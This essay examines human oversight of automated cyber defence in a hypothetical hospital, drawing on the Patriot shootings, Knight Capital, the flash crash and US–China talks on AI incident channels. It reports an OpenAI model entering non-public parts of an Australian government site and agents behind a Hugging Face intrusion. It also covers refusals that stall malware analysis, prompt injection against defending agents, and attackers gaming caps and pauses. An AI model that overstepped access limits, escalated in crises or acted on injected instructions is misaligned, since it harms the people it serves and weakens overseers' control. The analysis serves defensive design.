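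The exact refusal rates are uncertain because Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, and counted vague or generic help as refusal. In a sample of 200 responses, this method labelled 50 per cent as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35 per cent. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse. The students also typed single requests, whereas an agent working alone has nobody to notice a refusal and do the work by hand, so it might isolate a server and then fail to repair it.

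A provider's limits can therefore override the director's order without breaking any of her prohibitions. Refusing to analyse malware doesn't disconnect intensive care or delete a log, but it can leave the wards without their records for longer. Any advance test of the model should cover the whole response, from the first alert to the repaired server. The hospital should also keep some responses that need no language model, such as a fixed rule that can isolate the clerk's laptop even when the model refuses.

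## Whether people can notice, stop and undo a mistake in time

A runtime monitor blocks actions that break its rules, but software can make mistakes without breaking them. If the hospital's software may isolate office laptops, the monitor will let it isolate a laptop that no intruder has touched. Someone then has to notice the mistake, work out what is happening, stop the software from repeating it and reconnect the laptop.

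This kind of supervision works only if people can notice a mistake, understand it and override the machine before the harm becomes permanent.

### Damage before the stop

The number of mistakes before the stop is

mistakes = rate of mistaken actions × override time.

Suppose a faulty update causes the software to isolate ten harmless machines a second, and the analyst needs five minutes to stop it. By then, the software will have isolated 3,000 machines. At that rate, it would isolate every machine in a hospital with 1,000 machines in 100 seconds. To limit the number to 20, the analyst would have to stop the software within two seconds.

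A cap of 20 isolations per ten minutes also limits the number to 20 and gives the analyst the full ten minutes. The monitor should count isolations in the previous ten minutes, not reset its count at fixed times. Otherwise the software could isolate 20 machines just before a reset and 20 more just after it.

Override time also varies. An analyst who usually needs five minutes may need an hour when she is handling another incident, and in that hour the capped software could isolate 120 machines. Kang and colleagues would therefore judge an organisation by its 95th percentile override time, the time within which staff complete 95 per cent of overrides.

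### Degrees of reversibility

Some harm may remain even when a technician can reconnect a machine in minutes, and how much depends on the service the machine provides. Suppose the software wrongly isolates the payroll server and the blood bank's server at noon, and a technician reconnects both at 1:00. Payroll staff can still send the day's payments that afternoon, but a patient who needed blood at 12:20 may have suffered permanent harm. If the deadline for sending payments had been 12:30, the payroll outage would also have done lasting damage, though much less.

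The hospital therefore can't label isolation "reversible" once and for all. It has to ask how long each service can be missing, which may depend on the time of day. It also has to count the time needed to restore the service:

override time + restoration time < time until lasting harm.

If a ward can work from paper records for 15 minutes, and an analyst takes five minutes to stop the software and the server another 12 to restart and reconnect, the ward is without its electronic records for 17 minutes, two minutes longer than it can work from paper.

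### How often people catch a dangerous action

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it. The best recent measurement comes from programmers rather than security analysts. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and in its older setup it asks the user before each command that needs permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

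Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

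Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. Putting these testers behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. A hospital analyst has more reason to be careful, but she also sees far more alerts than a tester sees in one session. The experiment did not show how many safe commands the classifier would block.

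Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. The figure for sessions with the classifier was 2.4 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose whether to use the classifier, and those who did may have been doing different work.

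Many users remove some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections were probably disagreements about how to write a program, not about safety. But the difference suggests that the hospital's manager would do better to review one plan for containing an intruder than forty separate isolations.

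There is much less evidence from security teams, although people in the field often complain of alert fatigue. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article, calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability", but gives no measurements. The Anthropic experiment is a reason to expect the problem in security too. A hospital could measure the problem by occasionally adding a harmless test request to the approval queue and recording whether the analyst refuses it.

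### One minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system classified the returning Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

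The operators checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. If the operators had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

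The crew had a minute, which is long enough to decide not to press a button, but they had no reason to doubt the system's output. They were much like Wiener's operator, who had no information about when to use the off switch. A second minute might have saved the Tornado by giving the software time to correct itself, but it would not have made the crew better informed.

The system could be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong about a large share of its targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistakes therefore amount to about one per 20,000 coalition flights, but 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements. The hospital has the same problem if nearly all of its network activity is legitimate.

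After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to add a pause by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the 2003 shootings. In the F-18 incident, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

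The officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In that mode, the order to end the pause had the same effect as an order to shoot. The hospital's software could have a similar fault if it queued machines for isolation during a pause and isolated them all when an analyst lifted the pause. It should cancel the queue and assess each machine again.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. Hawley thinks this is harder than it sounds, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. He also warns against too much human control, because operators who do not let the machine act could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once.

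### Warnings without a stop

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had much longer than a minute to stop its software in 2012. The US financial regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, so it still contained an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code used a setting that had once switched on the old program. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August 2012, the missed server started the old program, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept buying and selling.

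Knight had received a warning before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error in the old program. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large volume of unexplained trades when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed the trades but not the firm's limits, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The trades had gone into an account that mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the unexplained ones had come from. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair it while it continued to trade.

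Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 a second, and eventually lost over $460 million. That is just over $10 million for each minute it took to stop the trading.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. A simple automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even before anyone understood the fault. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

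### A pause of five seconds

An automatic stop of this kind worked during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One fund had been using a program to sell E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second, with the last six points lost in five milliseconds.

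At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected the fall and paused trading in the contracts. Trading resumed five seconds later and prices stabilised, according to the regulators' report quoted in Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and so restored the supply of buyers.

CME Group was praising its own safeguard, but slides from the two American market regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the start of the recovery to the pause. CME Group pointed out that share prices, which had moved almost exactly with the futures until then, kept falling after the futures stopped. The share market had no similar safeguard. This is good evidence that the pause helped, although it comes from a single event.

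The exchange's software paused trading in response to the speed of the fall, so no one at the exchange needed to know who was selling or why. The pause ended automatically. It did not target the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising.

The pause did not undo the damage elsewhere. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they considered erroneous. Cancelling a trade returns the shares and money, but it can't reverse other decisions a trader made because of the trade. The length of the pause was also a matter of judgement. An official advisory committee thought five seconds had been enough that day but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Regulators introduced trial halts of five minutes for individual shares in the S&P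 500 after a price move of 10 per cent.

### Slow repair after a quick withdrawal

Stopping a mistake is not enough if the affected machines can't recover by themselves. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its security software, and Windows machines around the world crashed. The company withdrew the update in under two hours, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But many of the others could not start properly and download a correction, so technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand.

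Kang and colleagues mention the outage as an example of a security tool disrupting the services it protects, though they note that the defensive software did not mistake legitimate activity for an attack. The outage is still a useful warning about recovery, because mistaken isolation can also cut a machine off from the tools that would repair it.

Suppose the hospital's technicians can reconnect 20 machines an hour. They would need one hour to reconnect 20 machines but 150 hours, or more than six days, to reconnect 3,000. If *n* is the number of machines and *R* is the number the technicians can reconnect in an hour, the total time that machines spend offline is roughly

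*n* × (*n* / *R*) / 2 = *n*² / (2*R*).

With 20 machines, this comes to 10 machine-hours. With 3,000, it comes to 225,000. The number of machines is 150 times larger, but the total time offline is 22,500 times larger, because each additional machine makes the queue longer for others. If the hospital can reconnect all its machines at once with a single command, this problem largely disappears, but the command must travel by a route that the isolation does not block.

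### Staged rollout and rollback

Staged rollout means installing a change on a few machines first and waiting to see what happens. A hospital could install new detection rules on 10 machines, then on 100 and finally on the rest. A fault that affects every machine with the new rules would then show up while only 10 had them.

A small first group is likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in 100, a group of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 300 machines. The first group also needs to include the hospital's different kinds of equipment, because a rule that works on office laptops may fail on a ward's server.

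Knight's staged rollout did not reveal the fault. The firm began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that would use it did not start until 1 August, so the fault probably had no chance to appear before then. Nobody checked the technician's work either, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check could have found the server the technician missed.

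A staged rollout leaves most machines without the new protection for longer. A day's delay may be acceptable for a routine change, but not for a rule against an attack that criminals are already using. For urgent changes, the hospital could shorten each stage to an hour and keep a stricter cap on isolations until the last stage ends.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, and it helps only if that state was sound. Knight's technicians tried it under pressure and made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed the old program to run on those servers too.

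Kang and colleagues would require staff to rehearse the rollback for every reversible action and complete it within a time limit. Their instructions would include the order in which to restore systems and a way to check that each one works. If a rehearsal failed or took too long, the software would lose its authority to take that action until the staff passed a new test. This seems right, but rehearsals use up technicians' time and can interrupt services, and while the authority is suspended, the hospital has to respond to attackers more slowly.

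### Pauses, stop channels and drills

The hospital could copy the exchange and have its software pause automatically when something looks wrong, for example after it isolates ten machines in a minute or after staff reverse three of its isolations in a row. As with a cap, a low limit will also interrupt legitimate responses to a fast-moving attack.

Claude Code has a pause of this type. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This returns the decision to people, who caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They may do better here because they have seen fewer requests and know that something has gone wrong, but Anthropic did not test this.

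Analysts also need a stop control that still works during a failure. If the stop button is on an analyst's laptop and the software disconnects that laptop from the network, she can no longer use it. Kang and colleagues recommend at least two independent channels for stopping the software. The hospital might have a control on a separate network and a physical switch beside the server. If each fails once in 20 attempts and they share no parts, both will fail once in 400 attempts. The second adds very little protection if both depend on the same network or password.

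Each extra channel gives an intruder another way to switch off the defence. Kang and colleagues would therefore design the stop so that it reduces the software's powers without giving anyone new ones. Making the switch harder to use would also protect it from intruders, but would lengthen the override time.

Staff need practice using these controls, because skills fade when a machine does most of the work. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

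More training may not be enough. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its exercises and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blames training that rewards people for carrying out a set procedure. A hospital that always runs the same drill on a weekday morning would learn how quickly staff can stop a mistake they expect. It would learn more from an unannounced night drill in which the software gives a convincing but false alert, though such drills tire staff and take them away from other work.

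### Stopping a defence during an attack

The exchange's pause stopped everyone from trading in the contract, but if the hospital pauses its security software, the intruder can carry on. Disconnecting the whole network would stop the intruder but also cut off the wards.

The Patriot system shows that this drawback can be serious. After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By then the system had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, none had caused damage or casualties, and luckily no more arrived.

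Stopping the software is riskier for the hospital when an attack is likely. As before, a missed attack counts as a loss of 9 units and wrongly isolating a laptop as a loss of 1. Suppose the hospital normally has one serious intrusion a month and its software would prevent all of the loss. A month has 720 hours, so stopping the software for an hour adds an expected loss of 9 / 720 = 0.0125 units. This is an eightieth of the loss from wrongly isolating one laptop, so the analyst should stop the software as soon as she suspects a fault.

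If the evidence suggests an 80 per cent probability that an intruder is on the network, the expected harm from stopping the software rises to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units. It is then better to leave the software running if it will mistakenly isolate fewer than about seven laptops in the next hour. If it is likely to reach its cap and isolate 120 harmless laptops, the analyst should stop it even during an attack. These figures assume that the intruder did not cause the fault to get the software switched off.

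The analyst also needs options between leaving everything on and turning everything off. She could stop the AI agent from starting new isolations but keep the fixed rule for programs that copy passwords from memory, or she could turn off only the faulty detection rule. Either option would give up less protection than the Air Force did, but she can use it quickly only if engineers have already built separate controls.

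Stopping the software shouldn't automatically reconnect the machines it has already isolated. If it has wrongly isolated 19 laptops and correctly isolated one, reconnecting all 20 would let the intruder back in. The technicians could start with the machines that patients depend on, check each for signs of the intruder, and restore only the connections the ward needs. These checks lengthen restoration, so the hospital has to account for them when it decides which machines the software may isolate without a person's approval.

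## How attackers and rival states put limits under pressure

Limits that work well against software errors, such as a faulty update, can fail against an intruder who studies the hospital's rules and adapts to them. Governments have the further problem that their rivals run automated systems too.

### Rules that attackers can use

Account lockout is a simple example. Suppose the hospital locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords, to stop intruders from guessing. It has 4,000 staff, and their usernames follow an obvious pattern. An attacker can keep all of them out by sending 20,000 wrong passwords every half hour, or about 11 a second, without guessing one correctly. The wards lose access to their records even though the software follows its rule every time.

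A cap on lockouts would keep most staff logged on, but once the software reached the cap, the attacker could guess passwords for the remaining accounts without triggering a lock. A less harmful response would be better, such as slowing down repeated attempts, as Kang and colleagues suggest for their mass-lockout scenario, or requiring a second proof of identity so that a guessed password is less useful.

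The isolation threshold has a similar weakness, because an attacker can change how often alerts are right. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating the core server cost $1 million and isolating it in time saved $2 million, so the software should act above a probability of 33 per cent. Suppose half of one type of alert are real. Acting on ten of them saves $10 million and costs $5 million, a net gain of $5 million. If an intruder learns what triggers the alert and stages ten more on servers the intruder doesn't control, only a quarter are real. Acting on all 20 still saves $10 million but costs $15 million, so the software makes a net loss of $5 million with the same threshold.

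Attackers can also exploit the limits that protect the hospital from its own software. If the software may isolate only five laptops per department per hour, an intruder could stage alerts on five harmless laptops and then attack a sixth. If it pauses after staff reverse three isolations in a row, the intruder could trigger the pause by staging three obvious false alarms. The software should therefore call a person when it reaches a limit, and keep its few fixed responses running.

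Even a good prohibition can help an attacker who knows about it. If the software may never disconnect intensive-care equipment, an intruder has a reason to hide there. The hospital should keep the prohibition, because disconnecting a ventilator's monitor could kill someone, but it has to protect that equipment in other ways, such as strict network segmentation and a person on call.

### Deceiving an AI defender

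An AI agent can also be misled by what it reads, and an intruder can write some of what a defending agent reads, such as file names and log messages. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls this the foremost unsolved problem in the security of leading models. It explains that a language model processes everything it receives as one stream, so it has no principled way to separate commands it should follow from text it should only analyse.

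Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recently published defences, tuning their attacks to each one, and achieved success rates above 90 per cent. Results such as Progent's, where attacks succeeded only 1.0 per cent of the time on a standard set of cases, should therefore be treated with caution, because an attacker who knows the defence can keep changing the attack until something works.

In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on AI agents work even when the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. In one study they describe, Chen and colleagues built a system that writes misleading bug reports. The reports tricked software repair agents into producing patches that passed the usual tests but added serious security flaws. Geer's self-patching agent would be vulnerable to this kind of attack if it relied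 on the same tests.

The two experiments show that an agent's good record against ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how it will handle alerts designed to fool it. Neither measured how often an intruder could get a defending agent to isolate the wrong server.

A runtime monitor with fixed rules helps because it doesn't interpret the intruder's text. A deceived agent still can't delete logs if the monitor blocks every deletion. But the monitor will let the agent take a permitted action that it has been tricked into taking. If the agent is allowed to isolate laptops, an intruder may be able to make it isolate the wrong ones, up to the cap. When deciding what to permit, the hospital should therefore consider how much harm each action could do if an attacker chose the target.

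### Secret and random thresholds

The hospital could keep its thresholds secret or vary them at random. If the software picks each department's hourly cap at random from five to ten, an intruder who wants to be sure of using up the cap has to stage ten alerts instead of five, which gives staff more chance to notice.

Keeping limits secret and random does little for account lockout, since the attacker can keep sending wrong passwords until the account locks. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because an intruder inside the network may find the settings or work them out by watching how the software responds. Random limits also make the software harder for the hospital's own staff to predict, so the software should record each number it draws. Otherwise an auditor could not tell whether the software exceeded its cap or drew an unusually high one.

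Secrecy is therefore useful for details such as the exact number of alerts that triggers a pause. The director should still assume that attackers will learn the main rules, and choose rules she would still accept if they did.

### When two automated systems react to each other

Automated systems can do harm together without an attacker. Suppose an outside laboratory sends blood results to a hospital. The lab's software sends an unusual burst of results, and the hospital's software slows the connection. When the lab's software retries faster, the hospital's software classifies the retries as an attack and blocks the lab. The lab's software then flags the hospital's login as compromised and cancels it. The wards can't get blood results, even though each program has followed its owner's instructions.

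Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, warned in his 2018 book *Army of None* that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people can follow. He called this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, because trading programs can drive prices down in the same way. Rivals keep their systems secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the systems will interact.

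CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. It noted that American and Chinese nuclear command still required a human decision, but that shipboard defence systems, which might be involved in a naval confrontation, did not.

A little arithmetic shows why careful limits on one side may not be enough. Suppose one state's software answers each hostile act with *a* times as much disruption as it received, and its rival's software answers with *b* times as much. After *n* rounds, the disruption is

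original disruption × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ.

The first state ordered its software to hit back with less force than it received, but the exchange still escalates if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 1.5. Each round multiplies the disruption by 1.35, so after ten rounds it is about 20 times the original. If each response takes two seconds, ten rounds take 40 seconds. For the disruption to shrink, *a* would have to be below 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, but the rival is unlikely to reveal *b*.

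A fixed ceiling works better, because its owner can set it without knowing how the rival will react. If the first state's software may never cause more than 3 units of disruption, the rival's reply stops growing at 4.5 units. Real responses are unlikely to follow a fixed ratio, and a government might switch to a different weapon. The example shows only that an owner can't judge an instruction to retaliate in proportion without knowing how the other side will respond.

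### How war differs from trading

In the flash crash, one pause could stop all buyers and sellers because they had to use the same exchange. Rival states share no such system. Each state can stop its own software, but it may be exposed if the other side's keeps running.

Cyber defenders, unlike traders on an exchange, also have to work out who attacked them. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), an article by two Dutch military scholars, describes this as often "complex, slow, and uncertain". Attackers can hide behind other people's machines, and the same infrastructure often serves both civilians and armed forces.

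The Hugging Face intrusion shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but nobody connected the intrusion to OpenAI's test until 20 July. Software that counterattacked within seconds would have had to choose a target a week before anyone knew whose agents they were.

Third parties can also exploit uncertainty about who is attacking. Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* discusses how a third party could manipulate the information that leaders rely on to draw two nuclear powers into war. The article mainly covers misinformation and social media, but automatic retaliation could create a similar opening, because a third party would only have to attack one state from machines in the other.

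### What simulated crises can show

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put leading AI models in charge of imaginary countries and set them against each other in simulated nuclear crises. In most games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a model will treat nuclear weapons as off limits just because people do. They don't show how often a real crisis would escalate, because the researcher chose the scenarios and the available moves, and the models faced no real consequences. Governments can also choose not to give a model the options it had in the simulation.

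A simulation can still expose a bad limit, because a single breach shows that the limit doesn't always hold. A hundred simulations without a breach prove much less, since a real rival may do something that none of them included. An armed force could also simulate the same crisis with and without a ceiling on its own software's responses, and against opponents with many different values of *b*. This would show which limits depend on the rival's restraint. But the force would have to enforce the ceiling with a separate monitor, or the simulations would mostly test whether the software obeys it.

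### Keeping the defence at home

The risk of escalation falls sharply if automatic defence acts only on its owner's network. In the earlier formula, *a* is then close to zero, because the software does nothing that would provoke a response from the rival. This rule slows defenders only slightly. The hospital, for example, can cut off the intruder by isolating the clerk's laptop, without first finding out who or where the intruder is.

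Some actions inside an organization's own network still affect others, as the blocked laboratory found. The hospital could require a person to approve any action that cuts off a partner, or at least have its software call the partner's duty desk when it cuts the connection. If the software can't wait for a person, it could slow the connection until someone answers.

Governments sometimes want to go beyond containing an attack and disable the servers it comes from. Requiring a human decision is easier to justify here than for isolating a laptop, because a mistake could damage a hospital whose machines the attacker has hijacked, and another government might treat the mistake as an attack. Waiting also does less harm if the software has already contained the intruder in the defender's own network. The hardest case would be an attack that containment can't stop, such as a flood of traffic from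 thousands of machines abroad. Even then, the defender can usually filter the traffic or ask network operators to block it while a commander decides.

### An incident channel between the United States and China

States can also try to explain accidents to each other before anyone retaliates. The United States and China have been discussing an emergency AI channel for about three years, since their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's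 Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

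An OpenAI model has already caused the kind of incident the channel might cover. During an internal exercise in June 2026, it entered parts of an Australian government website for health statistics that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for espionage.

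In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a notice between the US and Chinese governments. Each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

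Progress since September has been slow, at least in public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. They had not announced a date for the November talks either. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later and said afterwards that minimal safeguards were a good thing. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

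*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommends a modest channel that would carry only technical information about incidents, impose no enforceable duties, and stay in regular use so that staff on both sides know how to operate it. This seems sensible, because a channel that officials first try during a crisis may fail for ordinary reasons, such as nobody answering.

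No such channel could stop the 40-second exchange in the earlier example. It would help over hours or days, while leaders decide whether an intrusion was deliberate. The sender would also have to know what had happened. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it ended, so Washington could hardly have sent a warning sooner. A government that receives a notice also has to consider that it may be a lie, since a state could describe a failed attack as an accident. The channel therefore works best between states whose software can't retaliate on its own in the meantime.

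### Pressure to widen the envelope

A state or company may also loosen its limits because it fears falling behind. The US Army discussed this with 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike at a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond.

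Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the wargame as more a seminar than a simulation, with executives offering suggestions and officers questioning them. It did not settle how much authority to give AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's main adviser on cyber matters, asked whether the Army should accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said his staff would work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Eubank told Axios, in *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), that if AI only assisted people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

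The exercise is better evidence of the pressure commanders feel than of the Army's need for more autonomous agents. It can't show that need, because the scenario assumed an enemy too fast for people. Many of the companies also sell AI or security products.

Accepting more risk in wartime can be consistent with strategic intent. If a missed attack on the core server would cost $9 million in wartime instead of $2 million, the threshold for isolating it falls from 33 to 10 per cent. A commander who sets both figures in advance has changed the limit on purpose. The danger is that someone loosens it during an attack, under pressure and without working out the costs. A person should also decide when the wartime setting applies, because if the software switched by itself after a surge of alerts, an enemy could stage the surge and then exploit the looser rules.

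The Army had not removed people by August, when Eubank said that humans were still responsible for all risk, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said. His staff train each agent for a particular role, watch it work and meet daily to set its limits. The same month, Pugh described a new project in which agents would respond to attacks together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

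Research on AI agents shows a large gap between attack and defence. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by how much they may do without approval.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only make recommendations | 0 | 5 (14.3%) |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 (6.4%) | 15 (42.9%) |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 5 (10.6%) | 10 (28.6%) |
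| 3 | Carry out a whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 (83.0%) | 5 (14.3%) |

The survey reports that all the offensive systems and 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones can act on their own to some degree. The defensive figure includes level 1 systems, which mainly assist people, so it makes defence look more autonomous than it is. Only five defensive systems can do a whole task largely alone. The other 30, also 85.7 per cent, keep some form of human approval.

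Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to acceptable risk. An offensive agent often works in an isolated test environment, where mistakes are harmless, while a defensive agent that isolates the wrong machine interrupts someone's work. Their figures describe published research systems, so they don't show how much authority real security departments grant. The figures also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether competition is widening the limits.

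Dotterrer and colleagues argue that organisations without good rules for AI agents must either deploy systems they can't properly oversee or delay while their adversaries face "no comparable constraint". They base this on discussions among the four of them and a review of other work, and they don't measure what adversaries allow their agents to do. The choice is also less stark than they suggest, because a defender only needs to contain an attacker in time, not match its autonomy. In the hospital's time budget, AI triage followed by a manager's approval was fast enough to contain the average intruder, even if no person controlled the intrusion.

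Rivals could also agree to keep some limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

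VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their opponents. Unless governments define which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The agreement as Bessent described it doesn't define "major" or specify how a person must be involved. An agent that isolates a server on its own side's network is probably not launching a major military operation, so the agreement would leave the Army free to automate that. If the agent disabled a server in the other country, each government would have to decide for itself whether the operation was major.
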